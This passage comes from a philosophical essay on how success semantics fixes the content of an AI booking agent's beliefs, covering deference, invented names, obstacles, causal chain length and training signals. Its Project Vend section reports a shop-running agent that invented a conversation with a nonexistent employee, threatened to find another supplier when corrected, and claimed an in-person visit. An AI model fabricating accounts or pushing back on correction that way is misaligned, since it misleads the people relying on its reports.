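The difference between these readers also affects what training can achieve. Suppose the restaurant has four tables of the right size, and the user always wants the same one. One agent knows which table that is but mistypes its number in 5 per cent of messages. The other knows only that the user has a usual table, and picks one of the four at random if it has to name one. The table below shows how many of 100 requests succeed.

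| Who reads the message | Agent that knows which table | Agent that doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A manager who knows the party | 100 | 100 |
| A new waiter who follows the number given | 95 | 25 |
| A new waiter who first asks where the table is | 100 | 25 |

If everyone who read the agent's messages in training were like the manager, both agents would get the same score. On the historical version of success semantics, training would then give no support to states about particular tables, since having them would not affect the score. With the new waiters, these states do affect the score, so training can select for them. The waiter who asks is better for training in one respect, because an agent that knows the answer loses no points for a typing mistake.

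### A shop that needed human hands

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small, real shop that depended on this sort of help. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff of Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked the shelves when the agent asked. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent. The shop lost money, partly because the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

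Some of its mistakes were failures of reference. For a time, the agent told customers to send money to a nonexistent account on the payment service Venmo. The word "Venmo" had a history of use, so on Koch's view it referred to the company, but the account details had no such history. The manager could find the usual table from an imprecise description, but a customer who understood that the agent meant the shop's account still couldn't pay into it without the real details.

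Under success semantics, the agent's belief can still be false rather than meaningless, because it would have been true if money sent to those details had reached the shop. A belief can apparently have a truth condition in this sense even if one part of it refers to nothing.

The agent also reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where there was no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, whereas Burge's patient accepted the doctor's correction. The agent then said it had gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace in person to sign its contract. Here deference worked, because the agent had borrowed the address from other people and referred to the same thing they do, the family's house in the television cartoon *The Simpsons*.

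In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools and additional shops in New York and London. The business now had few weeks in which it lost money. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent could also create payment links, which software generates for an existing account, so it no longer had to supply the account details itself. This presumably made payments more reliable, but it also removed a test of whether the agent had kept track of the right account.

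The shop's profits don't measure how much of its success came from the people who stocked it. Anthropic could test this by having the staff carry out every request exactly as written for a week, then ask the agent about any unclear requests the following week. If sales fell in the first week and recovered in the second, the agent had the necessary information but had been relying on the staff to work out what it meant. If sales stayed low, the staff had probably been supplying some of the information too.

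### Names that an agent invents

Deference can't explain how a name refers to something if nobody has used the name before. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They had GPT-4 choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet and later joined the Committee of Public Safety. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. In a harder version of the task, a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Those parts didn't exist until the model produced them, so no earlier text could have been about them.

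This is a problem for what Lederman and Mahowald call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are like libraries, passing on people's meanings without having beliefs or intentions. They defend the view for ordinary words, since a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare even if the copier ran by accident. For invented names, they look for some other point at which people's intentions could enter:

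- **Human feedback in training:** they expect that models without it could do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- **The designers:** their intentions would make identical models differ, as with the two teams.
- **The user:** a random process might happen to produce the same prompt, and the invented name would still seem to refer.
- **The reader:** this is the option they find most promising, but it gives meaning to too much. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, yet the frog would not be speaking English.

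The problem goes away if models have beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models may well have them if interpretationism is true. On this view, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well, meaning that the explanation is easy to use and makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances. Lederman and Mahowald do not argue that interpretationism is true, and they stress that it doesn't require a system to be conscious.

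A defender of bibliotechnism might answer that an invented name is short for a description whose words borrow their meanings in the usual way. But Kripke showed that a description can introduce a name without giving its meaning. Suppose the agent books tables for people who like to read over lunch, and in its notes it calls a quiet table behind a pillar "the reading corner". If the restaurant removes the pillar and the agent keeps sending readers to the same table, "the reading corner" was not short for "the table behind the pillar".

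Success semantics explains what "the reading corner" refers to by what the agent's bookings need in order to succeed. They work only if that particular table is free and quiet, whatever the user wants to read and whoever takes the message. Other speakers have already settled what an ordinary name refers to, but here the agent's repeated use of the name in successful actions would have to settle it. This explanation doesn't help with "Marion Starlight", since GPT-4 did nothing with that name except write the description.

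If the restaurant's staff start using the agent's name for a table, "the reading corner," they borrow the name's reference from the agent. A new waiter who hears the name from the manager can refer to the table without knowing who named it. If the agent later lost its notes and learned the name again from the waiter, it would be deferring to the staff for a reference they had originally borrowed from it.

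## How long the causal chain can be

The manager who remembers the usual table adds a link to the causal chain between the agent and the dinner, and the chain can continue past the dinner. Suppose the user wants to take an aunt out on Friday and ask her for a loan to open a bakery. The chain then runs from B through the tool call, the booking service and the restaurant to the table, and then through the aunt's good mood to the loan and the bakery. A theory of content has to specify which part of this chain B is about. B shouldn't be about the booking software just because the software is close, or about the aunt's generosity just because the user's plan depends on it.

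A limit on the length of the chain would be hard to set. We can count an email as one link or count every server that handles it, so a limit of ten links could give two answers for the same email. Limits on time or distance are no better. A woman who buys life insurance believes that the company will pay her children, and her belief is about that payment even if it is 40 years away and she never sees it. If long chains are a problem, it must be because more can go wrong in them and the agent tends to learn the result late or never.

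There are at least four views of how far along the chain a state's content can lie:

- There is no limit, as long as the success of the agent's actions still depends on the fact.
- The limit is the furthest link whose variation affected what the agent learned.
- The content is the nearest link that forms one natural condition and not a list of alternatives.
- Success gives content only to the states that directly guide an action, so it never reaches far.

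The last view owes much of its appeal to an objection about obstacles.

### True beliefs and closed roads

According to Whyte's principle, a true belief guarantees that actions based on it succeed. Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that something the agent never considered may get in the way. González de Prado Salas gives the example of someone who correctly believes that they poured water into a flask but can't quench their thirst because the flask has a hole in it. Simon Blackburn made the same point about what he called "unknown and unthought-of obstacles", a phrase Nanay quotes. The agent's beliefs may all be true in such cases, so this problem differs from that of false companion beliefs, which Papineau's simultaneous equations were meant to solve.

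Even if the restaurant is open on Friday, a table is free and the date is correct, a flood may close the only road to it. If we say that the agent also believed the road would be clear, we would have to give it beliefs about taxi strikes, fire alarms and sudden illnesses too, and Brandom thinks it implausible that anyone has a belief about every possible obstacle. Each further link in the causal chain adds more obstacles, so the objection is more serious for a dinner than for a confirmation message, and more serious still for a bakery.

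### Beliefs that rule out obstacles

Whyte replied that anyone who acts has a general belief that nothing will get in the way. When the flood closes the road, this "no-impediment" belief is false, so the failure doesn't count against the principle. Nanay argues that the reply fails on either of two definitions of the belief. If it is a belief that people need in order to be motivated to act, the reply fails because they don't need one. The party can set off for the restaurant without believing that the road is open, as long as they don't believe it is closed, and people often try things that they think may fail. If it is instead whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, the principle is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

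González de Prado Salas thinks the second criticism is too quick, because we can still learn something about what a belief is about by comparing different actions based on it. Take the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. If the pasta is rotten, cooking it in the water fails, but using the water to set a thermometer to 100°C still works. Enough salt in the water spoils the thermometer setting but not the pasta. So the belief isn't about the state of the pasta or the salt. But some obstacles affect both actions. At very low air pressure, water boils at a much lower temperature, so the pasta doesn't cook and the thermometer is wrong. Another action might rule out air pressure, but there could always be a further obstacle that affects everything the person is disposed to do.

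The flood is an obstacle of this kind. The dinner, the parcel and the forgotten coat together counted against the software reading of B, but all three tasks fail if the road is closed, so they can't distinguish "the restaurant is open on Friday" from "the restaurant is open on Friday and the road is clear". Phoning the chef on Friday for a recipe would distinguish them, but perhaps this agent never makes such calls. González de Prado Salas points out that if we add actions an agent isn't disposed to perform, the content depends on which ones we add.

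Dokic and Engel tried to supply the missing beliefs without overloading the agent. They count a belief as implicit if the agent hasn't considered it but would be justified in forming it from its experience of acting. Someone who drinks from the flask is in a position to know that it had no hole and that the cap wasn't stuck. González de Prado Salas replies that the objection concerns failures. When the flask leaks, the principle holds only if the thirsty person falsely believes there is no hole, and the experience of failing to drink can't justify that belief.

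The reply is even weaker for a booking agent, whose experience of acting usually ends with the confirmation. Even when the dinner goes ahead, the agent can't know from anything it has read that the road was clear.

Defenders of Millikan's theory have a better way to exclude the road. A frog's meals depend on oxygen and gravity as well as on flies. To exclude such background conditions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Shea and Bergman count only conditions specific to a state towards its content. A condition is specific to a state if, when the state is absent, the animal doesn't need the condition and it doesn't normally hold. This excludes the road, which is usually clear whether or not the agent is in B. It doesn't exclude the restaurant's being open on Friday, because the agent enters B mainly when a restaurant is going to be open.

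Millikan's requirement that whatever produces a state must have a systematic way of matching it to the world supports a similar reply. A frog's state can't mean that its food is uninfected and no crow is nearby, because nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries that information. Similarly, nothing the booking agent reads before it enters B carries information about floods. If an agent did check the flood warnings first, its state might well be about whether the party can get to the restaurant.

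Accepting either reply means conceding that a state's content depends partly on what the state responds to, so someone who wants success alone to determine content can't use either. Without that concession, though, B's content would include an endless list of things that didn't go wrong.

### States that directly guide an action

Nanay gives up more of the original theory. Someone who reaches for an apple has to represent its position, size and weight, and getting these right makes them more likely to pick it up. Nanay calls such states pragmatic representations, and holds that they are about the conditions that make an action more likely to succeed, whatever else the person believes. These conditions don't have to guarantee success, since the apple might explode when touched. The belief that there are cookies in the cupboard isn't a pragmatic representation, because it makes success more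 likely only if the person also has the right other beliefs.

These states can disagree with our beliefs. A poker chip surrounded by smaller chips looks larger than an identical chip surrounded by larger ones, but the illusion hardly affects how wide people open their fingers to pick it up. Some researchers have questioned the experiments that found this.

Nanay also needs a rule for where the action ends. A state that guides grasping an apple also helps with reaching for it, since reaching is part of grasping. It doesn't help with lifting the apple if the person has the wrong idea about how to lift apples. Nanay therefore pairs the state with the largest action it makes more likely to succeed regardless of the person's other states, which here is the grasp.

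This fits the robot's state M, which guides a gripper towards a mug, much better than it fits B. The closest thing to a pragmatic representation in the booking agent is whatever state makes it write Friday's date in the right field. That state helps the agent send a correct request, but the request leads to a dinner only if the agent is also right about the restaurant. On Nanay's rule, the action ends with the request. This doesn't support the software reading of B, because the theory doesn't cover beliefs like B, which need some other account of content.

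Nanay accepts that a pragmatic representation may be unable to distinguish one target from another. Archibald Leach and Cary Grant were the same man, and slapping one takes the same movement as slapping the other, so the state that guides the hand represents where the face is but not whose it is. By the same reasoning, a tool call to a real booking service and an identical call to a sandbox would count as the same action, and the state that guides it couldn't be about a real restaurant in particular.

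González de Prado Salas argues that the theory fails even for short chains, using the example of a frog that snaps at a fly. The frog aims at one point, but many conditions raise its chance of success. One is that the fly is in the Northern Hemisphere, if the frog is there too. Another is that the fly is slightly to the right of the point, since a gust of wind could push the tongue that way. Choosing the condition that raises the chance most brings back the list of obstacles, because the frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is at the point and no wind or falling leaf interferes than if the fly is merely at the point. Wind can spoil even a movement of a few centimetres, so shortening the chain removes some obstacles but doesn't solve the problem.

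### The red insect

Schulte's immediacy condition also favours near links, but it applies to a state's causes, not its effects. Schulte imagines an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium and have evolved to catch these insects only when they are red. The toad's state could mean "a red speck" or "a potassium-rich snack". Neither meaning is a list of alternatives, so Schulte's naturalness condition doesn't choose between them. On Neander's theory, the state may be about the potassium, because redness carries information about potassium. Schulte thinks potassium is too distant a cause for a perception to represent, and the immediacy condition selects the nearer cause, the redness.

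Garson finds the choice plausible but denies that it has anything to do with distance. As with the worm, the only dispute is over which of the insect's properties the toad represents.

Garson's objection holds for the toad but not for the booking agent. Suppose again that all the agent's sources share an origin, this time a calendar that the owners keep in the office. "The calendar lists the restaurant as open on Friday" and "the restaurant is open on Friday" are equally natural conditions, but they concern different things. Under the immediacy condition, B would be about the calendar, because it is nearer to the agent. If the owners forgot to change the calendar for the wedding, B would therefore be true on the Friday of the wedding, even for an agent that checked three sources.

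This is a reason not to extend Schulte's condition to beliefs, which are often useful because they go beyond the evidence. It isn't a counterexample to the theory, since Schulte offers the condition only for perception. Theories that start from a state's causes or from the information it carries commonly have trouble with distance. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent informational theories still assign content at the wrong distance.

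### The furthest link that affected training

The historical version of success semantics, on which past successes fix content, limits how long the causal chain can be. A fact can help explain why training kept states like B only if it varied in ways that affected the score. Gravity held the plates on the table at every dinner, so no score depended on it. Whether restaurants were open did vary, and this affected the score if developers scored dinners. B isn't about the aunt, because nobody scored loans.

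This limit can allow too long a chain. Suppose developers score the agent by whether its users renew their subscriptions. Renewals come after the dinner, vary, and affect training. If we always choose the furthest link, B is about whether a booking for Friday will lead to a renewal.

A thought experiment by Pietroski, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why that is hard to accept. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that occurs in response to red. These mutants enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski thinks it represents red, and points out that the kimu would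 eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

A similar test would work for the agent. If users renewed more often after a disappointing dinner, but the agent kept booking restaurants that were open and good, it would be odd to say that its states were about renewals.

Selection often favours a trait for every effect in a causal chain. In the encyclopedia's example, antelopes had altered haemoglobin that took up more oxygen, which let them live on higher ground, where better grass improved their health and their chances of breeding. Papineau's answer, for desires, is to pick out a part's "specific function", which is the immediate effect we attribute to it when we explain how a whole system works by giving each part a job. A desire for food is then for eating, and not for absorbing nutrients or surviving, to which other parts of the body also contribute.

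Papineau's rule sets a sensible upper limit for an agent scored on renewals. The goal of getting a table contributes by getting tables, while renewals also depend on the price and on how politely the agent writes. But the rule could stop too early, because a confirmation is a more immediate effect than a table. According to the encyclopedia, it is controversial whether the rule fully solves the problem.

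### Where the routes from one belief cross

Blackburn's version of success semantics sets no limit on the length of the causal chain. On this view, part of a belief refers to a thing if the actions based on that part, when they succeed, typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. The condition doesn't require the actions to succeed often, so obstacles that make them fail don't refute it. If floods and strikes ruined nine out of ten dinners planned at a restaurant, the tenth would still succeed partly because of something about the restaurant.

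González de Prado Salas doubts that we can say which facts explain a success without bringing in our own interests. Someone who studies flight will mention the air when explaining how a bird caught an insect, and someone else will leave it out. This is a fair objection to "because of", but requiring a condition to be specific to the state helps here too, since the air is much the same whether or not the bird has spotted an insect.

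Even with no limit on the chain's length, B's content extends only as far as whether the restaurant is open, because Whyte's principle requires a belief's truth to help with *any* desire. The aunt's mood affects only the loan, and the courier's van affects only the parcel, but all the goals depend on whether the restaurant is open. B's content would stay the same if the user's plans for the bakery went on for another 20 steps.

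This view of the causal chain's length seems right for the dispositional version, where content depends on what would succeed now. The historical version also requires a distant fact to have affected training strongly enough to make a difference.

### How much a true belief improves the odds

Nanay's comparison of probabilities suggests a simple way to measure this. Let

D = P(success if the belief is true) − P(success if the belief is false)

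Whether the action works depends entirely on the belief if D is 1, and not at all if D is 0. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each link in a chain works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and actions based on false beliefs never succeed. With n links, D is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.60 for 10 links and 0.36 for 20.

A smaller D takes more trials to detect. Write p for the chance of success if the belief is true and q for the chance if it is false. For the observed difference to be about twice its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation), we need roughly

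N = 4 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / D²

trials with a true belief and the same number with a false one. When p and q are both fairly near one half, the part in square brackets is about 0.5, so N is about 2/D². Halving D then means four times as many trials.

If false beliefs never succeed, the formula reduces to 4(1 − D)/D. The number then grows more slowly, like 1/D for small D, because even one success is strong evidence that the belief was true. This is unusual, because a party that can't eat at one restaurant often finds another. The table adds a second case, in which the party has a 50 per cent chance of getting dinner some other way whenever the booking fails.

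| Links | D if false beliefs never succeed | Trials of each kind | D if half the parties eat anyway | Trials of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.30 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 7 | 0.18 | 58 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 48 | 0.04 | about 1,350 |

The smallest numbers are rough because the formula is unreliable for a handful of trials. With 50 links, other ways of getting dinner halve D and multiply the number of trials needed by about 28.

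D can also be small when the chain is short. The agent that tries up to 20 other restaurants gets the party a dinner 88 per cent of the time even if B is false, so D can't be more than 0.12. A long chain can have a large D if the agent checks each link as it goes. If it notices every failure and tries that link once more, with the same chance of success, each link works with probability 1 − 0.05², or 0.9975. All 20 links then work about 95 per cent of the time, which is as reliable as a single link without a check.

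We can't use D to determine what a belief is about, for the reason González de Prado Salas gives about the frog. "The restaurant is open and nothing else will go wrong" has a higher D than "the restaurant is open". D is useful once we have a candidate for the belief's content and want to know how strongly success depends on it.

### Results that arrive late

Delay weakens learning in a different way. In Q-learning, a reward that arrives k actions later counts for only γᵏ of its value. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward 10 actions away counts for 35 per cent of its value, and one 20 actions away for 12 per cent.

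If the dinner is the only thing that developers score, discounting it doesn't change how many trials we need to detect its effect, because it shrinks the signal and the chance variation equally. The harm comes from competition with earlier rewards and costs. Suppose again that phoning the restaurant costs 0.01 and raises the chance of a table from 95 to 100 per cent. Phoning is worthwhile as long as

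0.05 × γᵏ > 0.01

which means that γᵏ must be more than 0.2. With γ at 0.9, the call pays if the dinner is up to 15 actions away, but not if it is 16 or more. With γ at 0.99, it pays up to 160 actions away. An agent with a heavy discount may therefore learn to ignore whether there will be a table, even if developers check every dinner and score it correctly. A reward for the confirmation, which arrives almost at once, would lose hardly any of its value.

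The discount counts the agent's actions, not days or causal links. If the agent books a table on Tuesday and does nothing else until the dinner three weeks later, the wait adds no discount. Developers can also leave discounting out and give the whole attempt one score, as Zhao and colleagues did in their simulated shop. But then every action shares the credit or the blame. If a late taxi ruins the evening, training also makes a good booking less likely. Such accidents should even out over enough attempts, which is another reason long tasks need more attempts.

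Waiting also causes practical problems. If a company retrains its agent every week, it will have retrained the agent about eight times before it can use the result of a dinner booked two months ahead, and by then the agent may book differently. Many results never arrive. If only one diner in five reports back, developers need five times as many bookings to get the same number of results, and more if the diners who report aren't typical.

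### A heater without a sensor and a cake with a reply

Suppose the agent tells a smart plug to switch on a heater on the restaurant's terrace. The chain has two links that each work 95 per cent of the time, so D is 0.90 if false beliefs never succeed. But the heater has no sensor, and nobody mentions whether it came on. The agent also orders a birthday cake for the user's friend abroad. That chain has 20 such links, so D is 0.36, but the friend always writes to say whether the cake arrived, and developers use the replies in training.

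Mistaken replies would weaken the signal. If 2 per cent of the failures looked like successes and 2 per cent of the successes looked like failures, the difference that training can detect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.34. The heater case has no replies, so training can detect no difference.

On the historical version, the cake can help determine what the agent's states are about, even though it is 20 links away. The heater is only two links away but can't, because the nearest fact that could have shaped the agent's states about it is the plug's acceptance of the command. The dispositional version gives content to the agent's states about both the cake and the heater. The heater is the clearer case, because success there depends more strongly on the belief. Neither version gives weight to the number of links in itself.

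### Why there is no last link

In the illustration, D falls by 5 per cent with every link, and no link is special. If we required D to be at least 0.5, a belief could be about a fact 13 links away but not one 14 links away. A slightly less reliable waiter could then change what B was about, even if the agent and the restaurant's opening hours stayed the same.

Content can also be definite when D is low, as with Millikan's example of bee dances that usually fail. In the historical version, D affects how likely training is to have favoured a state for tracking a particular fact. With 200 bookings of each kind, training would probably pick up a D of 0.30. It would often miss a D of 0.04, and chance could favour the wrong state. For some values in between, it may be unclear whether the fact explains why the state persisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Bergman's view that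 some indeterminacy in what a frog represents is acceptable because it resembles ordinary vagueness. We might say the same of these cases, which are like that of someone who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

A state about a distant fact also doesn't have to get all its content from results at that distance. The encyclopedia gives the example of John, who wants to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Selection can't have favoured this desire, because nobody has had it before. Papineau could answer that the desire is a new combination of parts that already have content from simpler beliefs and desires, although the encyclopedia adds that someone would have to work out the details.

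An agent could do the same with a booking for next year. It might have learned to track restaurants, opening hours and days of the week from bookings for tonight, where complaints arrive within hours and D is high. If the same parts of the agent produce its state about a Friday next December, that state can be about the restaurant before anyone knows how the evening went. Researchers could test this by altering the part that stands for the restaurant in tonight's bookings and checking whether next year's bookings change too. If they don't, the agent's states about next year would have to get their content from another source, or would have none until next year's dinners took place.
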